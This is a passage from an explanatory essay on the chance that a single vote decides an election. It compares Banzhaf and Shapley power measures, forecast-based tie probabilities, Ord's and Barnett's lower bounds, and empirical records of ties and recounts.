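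Even when each voter has little influence, a small group can decide the outcome. In the example above, ten people can start the war if they belong to the same tribe. Linial and colleagues also consider "spies", one in each tribe, who can always prevent the war by voting against it. In an evenly split electorate of a million under majority rule, a bloc of 2,000 people who vote together gets its way about 98 percent of the time. Kahn and colleagues proved that under every balanced rule, some group can nearly always get its way, and the share of the electorate it needs shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows.

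### Banzhaf's measure and Shapley's

Banzhaf's measure of voting power is influence at p = 1/2. The economists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published the main alternative in 1954. If the voters line up in random order to support a proposal, one person's arrival turns a losing group into a winning one. A voter's Shapley value is the probability of being that person. Each line-up has exactly one such person, so the values add up to 1.

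Guillermo Owen proved that the Shapley value is a voter's influence averaged over all p from 0 to 1. To see why, suppose everyone arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. If you arrive at time p, each of the others has already arrived with probability p, independently. The chance that your arrival makes the difference is then your influence at p, and p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The area 1/(n + 1) found above is therefore each voter's Shapley value under majority rule.

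The two measures can give very different results. Heilman uses Banzhaf's to assess the 1965 reform of the United Nations Security Council. Leaving abstentions aside, a resolution needed the votes of all five permanent members and at least two of the six others before the reform. Since then, it has needed all five and at least four of the ten others. The table gives both measures, calculated from these rules. Heilman's figures for influence are half of those in the first column, because Heilman divides by the number of possible voting patterns for all members instead of the number for all members except the one being measured.

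| Member | Influence at p = 1/2 (Banzhaf) | Influence averaged over p (Shapley) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent, before 1965 | 5.57% | 19.7% |
| Nonpermanent, before 1965 | 0.49% | 0.22% |
| Permanent, since 1965 | 5.18% | 19.6% |
| Nonpermanent, since 1965 | 0.51% | 0.19% |

Under the present rules, a permanent member has about ten times the power of a nonpermanent one on Banzhaf's measure and about 105 times on Shapley's. Heilman concludes from Banzhaf's measure that the reform gave each individual nonpermanent member more power, but on Shapley's each lost a little. The difference comes from values of p well above one half, which Banzhaf's measure leaves out. At p = 0.9, a permanent member's veto decides the result about 66 percent of the time, while a nonpermanent member's vote decides it about once in 28,000 votes.

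*On Shapley Values and Threshold Intervals* (Kalai and Lifshitz, 2025) shows that if every voter's Banzhaf value is tiny, every voter's Shapley value must be small too. The result applies to monotone rules that give both candidates a reasonable chance at p = 1/2. If no Banzhaf value is above some small number t, then no Shapley value is above a constant times log log(1/t) / log(1/t). This fraction shrinks very slowly as t does, so the bound can be loose. For majority rule with a million other voters, the fraction is about 0.28, while each voter's Shapley value is about one in a million. But Kalai and Lifshitz also construct a rule, based on tribes, for which the bound is nearly exact, so it can't be improved much for rules in general.

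The reverse is false. In their counterexample, the majority wins unless the margin is smaller than n^(2/3) votes, in which case one particular voter, the "judge", decides. With a million voters, the judge decides whenever the margin is below 10,000. At p = 1/2 a typical margin is 1,000, so the judge practically always decides and has a Banzhaf value close to 1. But the judge is likely to decide only when p is within about half a percentage point of 1/2, so the judge's Shapley value is only about 0.01.

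Kalai and Lifshitz show that Shapley values, not Banzhaf's, determine how suddenly the winner changes. If every Shapley value is at most t, A's chance of winning rises from near 0 to near 1 as p moves through an interval of length at most of order 1/log(1/t). The judge's rule is consistent with this result. Although one person decides every close race, the rule still reliably elects the better candidate if voters lean toward that candidate by more than about half a percentage point.

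Somebody deciding whether to vote in a particular election needs to average the influence function over the values of p that polls and past results make likely. Banzhaf's and Shapley's measures use the same function but don't suit this decision, because Banzhaf's leaves out how the electorate leans and Shapley's gives a 90 percent landslide the same weight as an even split.

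## What are the odds when nobody knows how the vote will split?

Two well-known uses of the coin-flip model give chances of a tie in a national election that differ by more than 2,600 orders of magnitude. Both figures below assume 122,293,322 voters, the turnout in the 2004 US presidential election, and ignore the Electoral College. If p is exactly one half, as Banzhaf assumed, the square-root law gives a tie probability of about 1 in 13,900. If p is 50.5 percent, the coin-flip model gives about 1.4 × 10⁻²⁶⁶⁰.

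The tiny figure comes from an example in the philosopher Jason Brennan's *The Ethics of Voting* (2011), in which a candidate's victory would be worth $33 billion to the public. Mangu-Ward (2012), in *Your Vote Doesn't Count*, explains this sum as an extra 0.25 percent of economic growth in one year. Multiplying the $33 billion by the probability of a tie makes a vote for this candidate worth $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰. But Barnett calculates that if p were 50 percent instead of 50.5, the vote would be worth $1.19 million, even after allowing for a coin toss to break ties.

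Mangu-Ward argues that the choice of numbers hardly matters, because a vote would be practically worthless even if the candidate were worth a thousand times as much. That is true within the model, since a factor of a thousand only turns 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰ into 10⁻²⁶⁴⁷. But the same article cites *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009), which estimated that an average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 election. At those odds, a $33 billion prize makes a vote worth about $550. The two estimates can't both be right, whatever the size of the prize.

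### What goes wrong at 50.5 percent

Banzhaf and Brennan treat p as known exactly. With 122 million independent voters, chance typically moves the vote share by only 0.0045 percentage points. If p is 50.5 percent, the favorite is practically certain to get 50.5 percent of the vote, and a tie would need a chance shift about 110 times the typical size.

In Barnett's smaller example, the trailing candidate's chance of winning or tying is already below one in a trillion. Barnett calculates that in Brennan's example it would be below 10⁻²⁶⁵², the chance of winning a one-in-a-million lottery 442 times in a row. Polling averages produce figures like 50.5 percent, but they can miss by several points, and Brennan's example leaves out that error.

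In *Casting the Decisive Vote* (2023), Ord describes the model's forecast as a tall, narrow peak. Banzhaf centers the peak on a tie and gets a very high chance of a tie. Brennan centers it half a percentage point away, so almost none of it reaches a tie. Ord says Brennan's approach amounts to assuming that the election will be close but not tied, and then finding that a tie is unlikely. Ord also cites a 1985 election in the Australian state of Victoria, where one more vote in a single province would have settled control of the upper house.

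In a 2020 post on the blog 200 Proof Liberals, *The Probability of Being Decisive and the Ethics of Voting*, Brennan accepts Barnett's criticism that the model's estimates are too low. The book's case against a duty to vote doesn't rest on those estimates alone. Brennan had already written in 2012, on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, that the book's next chapter contains a separate argument.

### The density result

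If you instead know only roughly how the vote will split, your forecast is a curve over A's possible vote shares. The area under the curve is 1, and its height at a given share is the forecast density.

The easiest forecast to work with is a flat one. Usher (2011), in *Three Stories about the Chance of Casting a Pivotal Vote*, supposes that there are a million other voters and that one party's share is equally likely to be anything from 48 to 52 percent. That range contains about 40,000 possible vote counts, and one of them is a tie, so T is 1 in 40,000. On the curve, this forecast is a box 0.04 wide, which must be 25 high to have an area of 1, and T is that height divided by a million. Pruss (2024), in *Does one's vote make a difference?*, finds that for any flat forecast that includes an even split, T is 1 divided by the product of n and the width. Science News' *Counting how votes count*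 reports that researchers use a range of 47 to 53 percent for close elections, which would make T 1 in 60,000 for the same million voters.

For a forecast of any other shape, average the chance of a tie over all the values p might have, and weight each value by the forecast density f(p):

T = ∫ f(p) × C(n, n/2) × p^(n/2) × (1 − p)^(n/2) dp

Everything after f(p) is one voter's influence function, which in a large electorate is practically zero except in a narrow band around one half. An ordinary forecast barely changes over such a short distance, so we can replace f(p) by its value at one half and take it outside the integral. What remains is the area under the influence function, which the previous section showed to be 1/(n + 1). For a large electorate, therefore,

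T ≈ f(½) / n.

Good and Mayer found this result in 1975, and Chamberlain and Rothschild found it independently in 1981. Myatt (2012), in *A Rational Choice Theory of Voter Turnout*, complains that the literature neglected it, and Owen and Grofman were still using a known p in 1984. Myatt explains that individual voters' quirks average out in a large electorate, so almost all the uncertainty about the result comes from uncertainty about how popular the candidates are. The coin-flip model omits that uncertainty and includes only the quirks.

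The result implies that doubling the number of voters halves T if the forecast stays the same, whether or not the race is even. In the coin-flip model, T falls more slowly than this in an even race and far faster in any other race.

### A worked example

Many forecasts look roughly like a normal, or bell-shaped, curve. If the curve has its center at m and a standard deviation of s, then

T ≈ 1 / (n × s × √(2π)) × exp(−(m − ½)² / (2s²)).

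Antognini applied this formula to Pennsylvania, with nine million voters, an even race and a polling error of 5 percent. This gave the chance of about nine in ten million mentioned in the first section.

The table uses a million other voters and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so A's share has about a two-thirds chance of falling within 3 points of the forecast. The last column shows the coin-flip model's result if p were known to equal the expected share.

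| Expected share for A | Underdog's chance of winning | T with an uncertain split | T if p were known exactly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 1 in 75,000 | 1 in 1,253 |
| 53% | 16% | 1 in 124,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁷⁸⁷ |
| 56% | 2.3% | 1 in 556,000 | 2 × 10⁻³¹⁵³ |
| 60% | 0.04% | 1 in 19 million | 3 × 10⁻⁸⁸⁶⁸ |

The chance of a tie still falls as the expected split moves away from even, but gradually. A tie is about three fifths as likely at an expected share of 53 percent as in an even race, and about a seventh as likely at 56 percent. Compared with the coin-flip model, uncertainty about the split makes a tie about 60 times less likely in the even race and vastly more likely in the others.

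Even slight uncertainty about the vote share greatly raises the value of a vote in Brennan's example. With the same 122 million voters, expected share of 50.5 percent and $33 billion, and a coin toss to break ties, a standard deviation of a tenth of a percentage point, far more precise than any poll, raises the value to about 20 cents, and one of 3 points raises it to about $1,770.

The last row of the table is less reliable than the others. At 60 percent, a tie requires an error of more than three standard deviations, and there is little evidence on how often forecasts miss by that much. Statistical Modeling's *Concerns with our Economist election forecast* compares the normal curve with the t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails. The chance of landing more than three units above the center is about 0.1 percent for the normal curve and 2 percent for the t distribution.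 Using the t distribution and keeping the standard deviation at 3 points raises the chance in the last row from 1 in 19 million to 1 in 6.2 million. In the 53 percent row, the chance falls only from 1 in 124,000 to 1 in 156,000.

### Which uncertainty counts

*Correlation, Partitioning and the Probability of Casting a Decisive Vote* (Le Breton, Lepelley and Smaoui, 2016) shows that whether a link between voters produces this result depends on how many voters it connects. In one of the paper's examples, the whole electorate consists of couples. Each couple has its own p, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so partners vote the same way two thirds of the time. That is a strong link, but with a million voters T only falls from 1 in 1,253 to about 1 in 1,450. This is because the couples are independent of one another, so the votes of half a million couples cancel out nearly as well as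 those of a million individuals.

Le Breton and colleagues prove that T stays of order 1/√n if the groups' maximum size doesn't grow with the electorate. If the number of groups is fixed and they grow with the electorate, T is of order 1/n. Families and workplaces are therefore too small to lower T to order 1/n. The uncertainty has to concern something that moves a large part of the electorate together, such as a recession, a scandal or an error that affects all the polls.

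The probability of a tie also depends on what the forecaster knows, so it isn't a fixed property of the election. Usher points out that two people with different information can reasonably give different probabilities for the same election, although every voter in it has the same power to change the result. Someone who has seen a good poll with A at 56 percent should think a tie less likely than someone who has seen no polls and expects a close race.

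### Ord's lower bound

The density result requires a forecast curve, and people can argue about its shape. Ord found a minimum for T that needs only n, u (the underdog's chance of winning), and the assumption that the forecast has a single peak. A forecast has a single peak if the probabilities of the possible vote counts rise to a highest point and then fall.

Line up the possible counts for A from 0 to n, with the tie in the middle. There are n/2 counts on each side. The peak can't be on both sides, so on at least one side the probabilities never fall as you move towards the tie. Every count on that side is therefore at most as likely as the tie, which means that the whole side has a probability of at most (n/2) × T. But each side is a victory for one of the candidates, and neither candidate's chance of winning is below u. So (n/2) × T is at least u, and

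T ≥ 2u/n.

In an even race, the minimum chance that one vote decides the election is 1/n. This minimum falls to 1/(5n) if the underdog has a 10 percent chance of winning, and to 1/(50n) if the underdog has a 1 percent chance. A chance of 1 in n is a useful benchmark because the total benefit of electing the better candidate also tends to grow with the number of people.

Ord adds that the argument works for any kind of probability, as long as u and T are the same kind. If you personally give the underdog a 10 percent chance, and your forecast has one peak, then to be consistent you have to give a tie a chance of at least 1/(5n).

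The argument extends to other kinds of elections. If a measure needs a two-thirds majority, the longer side of the line contains 2n/3 counts, so the minimum is 3u/(2n). For a parliament, Ord applies the bound once to the voter's constituency and once to the contest between constituencies, then multiplies the results. If a constituency has 70,000 voters and its underdog has a 25 percent chance of winning, one vote has at least a 1 in 140,000 chance of deciding the seat. If the national underdog has a 10 percent chance of winning a majority of 600 equal constituencies when this one is tied, the seat has at least a 1 in 3,000 chance of deciding the majority. The combined minimum is 1 in 420 million, which is especially cautious because it assumes the worst case twice.

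The bound doesn't guarantee everyone a chance near 1 in n. Andrew Gelman gives California as a counterexample in the comments on *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, a Statistical Modeling post about Ord's proof. About 15 to 20 million people vote in California in a presidential election, and under any reasonable forecast a tie there is far less likely than 1 in 20 million. Another commenter replies that the 1/n figure applies only when the candidates have equal chances. The bound gives a very small minimum for California because u is very small there.

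### Barnett's stronger bound

Ord's worst case spreads the results evenly over an entire side, so that the underdog is as likely to win every single vote as to win by two. No real forecast looks like that. Barnett gets a minimum five times higher by making two assumptions about what happens when the favorite does badly:

- Partial unimodality: the favorite is at least as likely to get exactly half of the other votes as to get any particular smaller number.
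- Narrow upsets: if the favorite fails to get a majority, there is at least an even chance that the margin is within ten percentage points.

The proof is short. The favorite fails to get a majority with probability u. (Barnett includes a tie in this figure, which makes no practical difference in a large electorate.) By the narrow-upsets assumption, the favorite then has at least a u/2 chance of getting between 45 and 50 percent. That range contains n/20 possible counts. By partial unimodality the tie is the likeliest of them, so it must have at least an equal share of their total probability:

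T ≥ (u/2) / (n/20) = 10u/n.

With a 10 percent chance of an upset, T is at least 1/n. In an even race it is at least 5/n.

As evidence for narrow upsets, Barnett looked at US Senate elections from 2010 to 2018, using polling averages to identify the favorites. There were 12 upsets, and only one, in Kansas in 2014, had a margin above ten points. Twelve is a small sample, but the assumption requires only half of upsets to be narrow. The argument for partial unimodality is that a poll showing 53 percent support is most likely if true support is 53 percent, a little less likely if it is 52 or 54, and much less likely if it is 30 or 80. So a forecast based on the poll should have one peak, somewhere near 53.

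Barnett's *Utilitarianism and Voting* (2024) replaces the narrow-upsets assumption with the more intuitive assumption that the underdog has less than a 1 percent chance of winning by 20 points or more. If the underdog's overall chance of winning is at least 15 percent, the chance of a tie or a smaller victory is at least 14 percent. With 1,000 other voters, that 14 percent is spread over the 101 possible counts from 500 to 600 votes for the underdog. A tie is again the most likely of these, so T is at least 0.14/101, or about 1.4/n.

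These minimums can be far below a realistic estimate. In the 53 percent row of the table, u is 15.9 percent and T is 1 in 124,000. Ord's bound is only 1 in 3.2 million, about 25 times too low, and Barnett's is 1 in 630,000, about 5 times too low. Neither should serve as an estimate if you have a forecast, but they are useful for ruling out numbers like Brennan's without a detailed model. Barnett calculates that in Brennan's election, even a chance of 1/n would make the vote worth about $135.

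### Forecasts with two humps

Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker*, accept that Brennan's model is wrong and that upsets are usually narrow. They object to partial unimodality. Suppose that polls project 52 percent for a candidate called Daisy. They describe several situations in which 48 percent is a more likely result than 50:

- A group of voters is hard to poll. Either the pollsters have solved the problem and Daisy will get about 52 percent, or they haven't and Daisy will get about 48.
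- The polls are accurate, but a late event such as a terrorist attack would move 4 percent of voters to Daisy's rival, Donald.
- About 4 percent of voters follow a guru, who currently favors Daisy but may have a change of heart.
- Donald belongs to a minority that rarely votes. News of a close race would bring its members to the polls and put Donald ahead.

In each case the forecast has peaks at 52 and 48, with a dip between them at the tie. Liron and Enoch say that Barnett repeats a version of Brennan's mistake by assuming that the possible results cluster neatly around the projection.

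Their cases are realistic. Polls for the 2016 US presidential election had too few white voters without college degrees, and late swings have upset other forecasts. But their evidence for a dip at the tie is weak. They point to Nate Silver's forecast for the 2014 Senate elections, in which the Republicans were most likely to hold 52 seats but more likely to hold 49 or 50 than 51. That is a forecast of seats, and a voter needs a forecast of votes in one race. Suppose that a single polling error affects three close races equally. The same party will probably win all three, so the forecast of seats has two humps even if the forecast of votes in each race has one. Barnett's 2024 essay cites the same article by Silver to show that election models have single peaks.

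Liron and Enoch also cite Mulligan and Hunter's *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote* (2003), which found that closer margins were more common in elections to US state legislatures, except among the very closest. But a tally of past margins combines thousands of elections. If half had forecasts centered on 53 percent and half on 47, the tally could dip at 50 even though every forecast had one peak. Recounts may also affect how often the official margin is tiny, as Mulligan and Hunter suggest.

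Still, the objection doesn't depend on this evidence, since a voter could have good reason to expect one of two distinct results. To test how much difference that makes, we can center one hump at 52 percent and the other at 48, each a normal curve with the same standard deviation. A tie is two points from both centers, so T doesn't depend on which hump is more likely. The table again assumes a million other voters.

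| Standard deviation of each hump | Shape of the forecast | T |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 points | One peak | 1 in 94,000 |
| 2 points | One peak with a flat top | 1 in 83,000 |
| 1.5 points | Two humps if they are equally likely | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 point | Two humps if they are equally likely | 1 in 185,000 |
| 0.5 points | Two humps with almost nothing between them | 1 in 37 million |

Two normal curves centered four points apart merge into a single peak unless their standard deviation is below 2 points. With the 3-point standard deviation used earlier, the hard-to-poll group and the guru don't create a second peak.

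With a spread of 1 point and equally likely humps, partial unimodality clearly fails, because a tie is only about a quarter as likely as a result of exactly 48 percent. Even so, T is slightly above 1 in 200,000, the minimum that Barnett's formula gives for an even race. T drops below 1/n only when the spread is less than about 0.7 points, and it falls quickly as the spread shrinks further.

A spread of half a point would require unusual knowledge. You would need a poll of about 10,000 people to get the sampling error that small, and the poll could have no other errors except the one that separates the humps. You would also have to know the size of that error. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the guru turns against Daisy, and the guru's following is equally likely to be anything from 2 to 6 percent of voters. The lower hump then stretches from 46 to 50 percent, and T rises from 1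 in 37 million to about 1 in 265,000.

Barnett replied similarly to Liron and Enoch in correspondence, arguing that if the possible swing is about as large as the lead, the second hump is centered near a tie and makes one more likely. If the humps have a spread of 1 point and the guru has a 30 percent chance of changing sides, reducing the guru's share of voters from 4 percent to 2 percent nearly triples T, to 1 in 63,000. Liron and Enoch answer that the swing can't always match the lead. In the case of the minority that rarely votes, a large lead would never set off the swing. That is right, but a voter needs only some chance that the two nearly match.

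A two-hump forecast lowers T more when the humps are far apart. Barnett had already described such a case, in which one poll shows 55 percent, another shows 45, and you suspect that one is fraudulent. With a spread of 1.5 points around each figure, T falls to about 1 in 10 million. Ord shows that a weaker minimum still applies. If each possible scenario has a single peak, you can apply the bound to each and average the results. Someone who expects a landslide but doesn't know for whom, and who gives the loser a 5 percent chance in either case, still has a chance of at least 1/(10n).

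Barnett could say that voters rarely know where the humps are, so hidden humps don't affect what it is rational for them to do. Liron and Enoch suspect that uncertainty about the shape of a forecast is different in kind from uncertainty about the result, and that voters may not be entitled to combine the two. This is hard to accept, because a voter who thinks a late swing might move 2, 4 or 6 percent of the electorate can weight each possibility and add up the chances of a tie, as any forecast does with things the forecaster doesn't know. Liron and Enoch are more convincing when they say that some voters know a great deal about their own district. If you know that a local leader controls 4 percent of the vote, and you can predict the rest to within half a point, you should think a tie very unlikely.

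## How often do single votes decide real elections?

We can check these formulas against election returns. In *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*, Mulligan and Hunter examined 56,613 contested US elections and found ten that officially ended in a tie or a one-vote win.

### What the returns show

"The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote" covers 16,577 races for the US House of Representatives from 1898 to 1992 and 40,036 state legislative races from 1968 to 1989. Most were not close, with a median winning margin of 22 percent of the vote in the House races and 25 percent in the state races. Only one House race was decided by a single vote. In 1910, the Democrat in New York's 36th district won by 20,685 to 20,684. Two state races were tied, and seven were won by one vote.

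Voters will care more about the share of ballots that were pivotal than about the share of races. The 20,685 winning ballots in New York were about 1 in 89,000 of all the ballots in the House sample, which Mulligan and Hunter round to 1 in 100,000. They give 1 in 15,000 for the state races, but that figure includes about 24,000 ballots that changed nothing because they were cast for candidates who lost by one vote. Without those ballots, it is about 1 in 26,000.

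One race is a poor basis for a probability, so Mulligan and Hunter also counted near misses. Nobody can predict an election well enough to say that a margin of 2 votes is more likely than a margin of 20. Small margins should therefore all be about equally common, except that ties should be half as common as one-vote wins, because either candidate can win by one. In the House sample, 304 races had margins below 500 votes, or about 0.6 races for each vote of margin. That implies 0.6 one-vote wins and 0.3 ties, or 0.9 such races in total, and the sample contained one. The method can estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, as long as there have been enough near misses.

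In the state sample, 996 races had margins below 100 votes, which implies about 15 ties and one-vote wins, but there were only nine. Chance alone would produce a shortfall that large about one time in 13.

Mulligan and Hunter split the state races into 50 groups by number of votes cast and found that doubling the votes roughly halves the frequency of ties and one-vote wins. With 20,000 votes, about 1 race in 6,000 is tied or won by one vote. About two thirds of the ballots in such races are pivotal (all of them in a tie, and the winner's half in a one-vote win), so a ballot's chance of being pivotal is about 1 in 9,000, or roughly 2/n. The density result gives the same chance when the forecast density is 2, as it would be if A's share were equally likely to be anything from 25 to 75 percent.

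The average chance of casting a deciding vote covers all contested races, including hopeless ones. If you know that a race is even, and your forecast has a standard deviation of 3 points, the probability density at a tie is 13 and your chance is more than six times the average. Unlike in larger races, very close results become more common as the number of votes rises in House races with fewer than 30,000 or 40,000 votes. Mulligan and Hunter guess that a close race brings out more voters, but they don't test this.

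### The missing one-vote margins

The smallest margins are rarer than this method predicts. Only 29 state races had margins of one to four votes, while 39 had margins of 11 to 14, 46 had margins of 21 to 24, and 49 had margins of 51 to 54. Some of this is noise, since margins of 31 to 34 also occurred in only 29 races. But Mulligan and Hunter suspected that recounts were partly responsible, and searched old newspapers to find out what had happened in their ten closest races. The result stood in five of them, and the table shows the other five.

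| Race | Official result | What happened later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US House, New York, 1910 | 20,685 to 20,684 | Corrected arithmetic made it 20,690 to 20,684 |
| Wisconsin House, 1968 | 6,522 to 6,521 | A judge put the margin at two votes |
| Rhode Island Senate, 1978 | 4,110 each | A new election ended 2,546 to 2,038 |
| North Dakota Senate, 1978 | 2,459 to 2,458 | A second recount gave the other candidate a six-vote win |
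| Massachusetts Senate, 1982 | 5,352 to 5,351 | A recount made it 5,378 to 5,347 |

Replacing the official results with the later ones leaves one tie and four one-vote wins. Mulligan and Hunter suggest that the chance of casting a pivotal ballot might then be only 1/n. But they looked up only the races that were officially within one vote, so they could find recounts that widened those margins but not recounts that narrowed a larger margin to one vote or a tie. They partly acknowledge this limitation. The Associated Press reported one such narrowing in a 2022 race for the Connecticut House, where a recount cut a six-vote lead to one.

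### Recent ties and one-vote wins

Most races that come down to one vote are small. Ballotpedia's *Elections decided by 10 votes or fewer* (2025) lists 660 US races from 2018 to 2025, including 94 with a margin of one vote. Nearly half of the 94 had fewer than 100 votes, and many of those were council races in small North Carolina towns. Only five had more than 10,000 votes. The largest was a 2022 race for the Massachusetts House, which ended 11,763 to 11,762.

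*Think Your Vote Doesn't Matter?* (Lucas, 2026) gives much bigger numbers from a Public Interest Legal Foundation database, which lists 1,371 ties and 530 one-vote wins since 1992. One-vote wins should be about twice as common as ties, so the database is probably missing a great many of them, perhaps because a narrow win in a village is less likely to make the news than a tie settled by a coin toss.

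Recent state and local elections include several one-vote wins and ties. Four incoming members of the New Hampshire House won by one vote in November 2026, according to Political Wire's *Recounts Find Four Who Won by a Single Vote* (2026). A year earlier, two races for township trustee in Ohio tied on the same day. In one, each candidate had 122 votes, and a hand count confirmed the tie after a coin toss had settled it (Dayton Daily News, *Hand count confirms coin toss election race in Miami County*). In the other, each candidate had 489 votes until a recount found one more for the man who had already won the coin toss (The Marietta Times, *Rare occurrence*, 2025). Officials in Corpus Christi, Texas, spent three days in meetings on how to break a tie for a council seat (The Texas Tribune, 2025).

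Ties in larger electorates are rarer, but some have had large consequences. In 2017, a race for the Virginia House of Delegates ended in a tie after more than 23,000 people voted. Officials drew a name from a bowl, and the draw gave Republicans control of the chamber by one seat (WYSU, 2018).

The 1985 Australian case that Ord cites was even larger. In Nunawading Province, Victoria, the Labor and Liberal candidates finished with 54,821 votes each. The returning officer broke the tie by drawing the Labor candidate's name from a ballot box, but a court then ordered a new election, which the Liberal candidate won comfortably.

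### Do recounts and courts make a single vote irrelevant?

Nunawading illustrates an objection to the idea of a pivotal vote. If a tiny margin leads to recounts, lawsuits and new elections, officials and judges seem to decide the result rather than any single voter.

Vote counts are imprecise. In the Virginia race, the Republican first led by ten votes, and a recount then put the Democrat ahead by one. Three judges then accepted a ballot with both bubbles filled in and a slash through one, which tied the race, according to an account in The Rheumatologist. In a 2012 Missouri primary, one candidate led by 1,823 votes to 1,822, but the county refused to certify the result because 102 voters had received ballots for the wrong district (Pew Charitable Trusts' *Elections Decided by One Vote are Rare* (2012)). In a much larger error, Ohio officials found in 2026 that they had left more than 2,500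 ballots out of the final results of a legislative race, and counting them appeared to reverse the outcome, according to ABC News' *Recount nearing completion in Ohio county* (2026). The county certified the updated results on December 4, after a recount (Associated Press' *U.S. election board in Ohio county with missing votes certifies updated results* (2026)).

A fuzzy threshold for winning spreads a vote's influence over many possible results without reducing the total. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi prove this in an appendix to *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (2004).

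Suppose a million other people vote, and you forecast a 1 in 75,000 chance of each possible count near an even split. If officials count perfectly, voting for A instead of B changes the winner only if the other votes are tied, so your chance of deciding the election is 1 in 75,000.

Now suppose that any count within 100 votes of an even split ends up in court. A is sure to lose with 100 votes fewer than half and sure to win with 100 more than half. In between, each extra vote raises A's chance of being declared the winner by 1/200, so no single vote settles the result. But your vote now has this effect at 200 possible counts, instead of raising A's chance from 0 to 1 at only one. The chance of landing on one of those 200 counts is 200/75,000, and multiplying that by 1/200 gives 1 in 75,000 again.

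Each extra vote for A can raise A's chance of winning by a different amount, but these steps always add up to 1, because the chance climbs from 0 at a clear defeat to 1 at a clear victory. If the law requires a recount below a certain margin, A's chance may jump at that margin, and your vote could be the one that triggers the recount. Sometimes voters petition for a recount instead, as they did after a Democrat finished 28 votes ahead in a Pennsylvania House race in November 2026 (Walker, 2026, *Razor-close Pennsylvania state House election may be heading to a recount*). A court that favors B only moves the steps to counts at which A is slightly ahead, and those are about as likely as a tie.

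The proof assumes that the forecast gives nearly the same probability to every result in the disputed range. That is reasonable if disputes arise only within half a percentage point of an even split and the forecast could be off by two points or more, the figures Gelman and colleagues use. The assumption would fail for someone who could predict the vote to within a few hundred ballots.

A commenter on a blog post Gelman wrote before the 2016 election raises a harder version of the objection. If cheats can secretly add thousands of votes to one side, they will push close elections away from a tie, so the curve of possible results will have a deep notch in the middle. Gelman replies that a 1 in 1,000 chance of such interference would lower the chance of a decisive vote by about a thousandth, or perhaps by a tenth if the interference were more likely in close races. A more general reply is that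 the notch is in the official results, while the argument above needs a forecast of the votes people actually cast, which has no notch. If cheats can add 5,000 votes for B, A needs about 5,000 more honest votes than B to win, and one honest vote can decide the election at that margin instead of at a tie. Cheating makes votes less influential only if it would settle the election however people voted.

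This also explains Mulligan and Hunter's missing one-vote margins. Recounts can make official margins of zero or one rarer without reducing a vote's influence. The frequency of slightly wider margins is therefore a better guide to that influence, and the estimate of 2/n is more believable than 1/n.

### Usher on models and records

The coin-flip model's predictions differ greatly from actual election results. Usher (2011), in *An Alternative Explanation of the Chance of Casting a Pivotal Vote*, compares the model with Canadian results collected by the political scientist André Blais. One of 4,626 constituency races between 1945 and 1997 ended in a tie. In 1997, 5 of 295 constituencies had margins of 100 votes or fewer, which suggests about one tie in 5,900 races. Usher halves both rates because a coin toss would settle a tie, and concludes that turning out to vote has about a 1 in 10,000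 chance of changing the result. The coin-flip model puts that chance at 1 in 400 billion for 100,000 voters with p at 49 percent.

The two Canadian figures agree partly by luck. Chance could easily have produced no ties or three, so a single tie is weak evidence by itself. But chance could not explain a 40-million-fold gap. Like Barnett, Usher objects that the model greatly overstates how certain the winner is. He says anyone who believed it should be willing to bet $10 million against one cent that the party on 49 percent will lose.

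Usher also doubts the records, and calls the historical method "a black box generating numbers" because it doesn't explain why ties are as common as they are. Past elections may also be a poor guide to the next one, which may be much closer or much more lopsided. In his alternative model, each voter puts a money value on a victory for the left-wing party, and a random shock raises or lowers everyone's value by the same amount. In his example with 10,000 voters, the left is equally likely to end up with any number of supporters from 4,500 to 6,000, so T is 1 in 1,500.

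Usher's model is a flat forecast with an economic explanation of where the uncertainty comes from. It gives plausible chances, but Usher chose the size of the shock, so the rough agreement with the records doesn't test the model. A real test would compare something that the models predict differently.

### Does the chance fall like 1/√n or 1/n?

If the square-root law holds, an electorate 100 times larger will typically have percentage margins a tenth as wide. Percentage margins won't depend on the size of the electorate if the probability of a tie instead falls in proportion to the number of voters.

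Gelman and colleagues tested this in their 2004 article by fitting a curve to real results, with the percentage margin proportional to n raised to some power. A power of −0.5 would support the square-root law, and a power of 0 would support 1/n. The best fit was −0.16 for the presidential vote in each US state from 1960 to 2000. They repeated the test for the lower and upper houses of state legislatures, the US House, the US Senate and national elections in Europe. Every power was closer to 0 than to −0.5, and the results as a whole were roughly consistent with −0.1. At that power, margins in an electorate 100 times larger are about 37 percent narrower, compared with 90 percent under the square-root law.

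They also ran a simulation to find out why the square-root law fails. They took the presidential vote in every congressional district, adjusted each year's results so that the country split evenly, and grouped the districts at random into imaginary states. The best-fitting power for these states was −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 that the law predicts. Adjusting and shuffling the results had removed the swings that move a whole state, region or country together, which remain in real elections. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000. If it had behaved like 38 independent Vermonts, its vote share would have varied only about a sixth as much as Vermont's, but it varied more than that.

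This result affects how votes should be weighted in a council where each member represents a country or a state. Penrose argued for square-root weights on the assumption that a citizen's chance of deciding the vote at home falls like 1/√n. If it falls like 1/n, equal influence requires weights proportional to n. Penrose wanted a nation of 400 million to have ten times as many votes as a nation of 4 million, but the 1/n rule would give it 100 times as many. Taking the power of −0.1 literally would give it 63 times as many, though Gelman and colleagues hesitate to recommend this because the proportional rule is close to it and easier to explain.

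Defenders of the square-root rule reply that a constitution should count every combination of votes equally because every voter is free to choose. Gelman and colleagues answer that a model with shared swings can treat all voters equally without treating all combinations as equally likely. This seems right, because their rule gives no country extra weight for its current opinions and relies only on a pattern they found in every system they examined.

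In a small council, proportional voting weights can still fail to give members proportional power. If four members have 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes, any two of the first three make a majority, so those three have equal power and the fourth has none. The Electoral College, with 50 states and the District of Columbia, is large enough that this matters little. Under random voting, a state's chance of deciding the presidency is proportional to its electoral votes to within 10 percent.

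### The chance of deciding a presidential election

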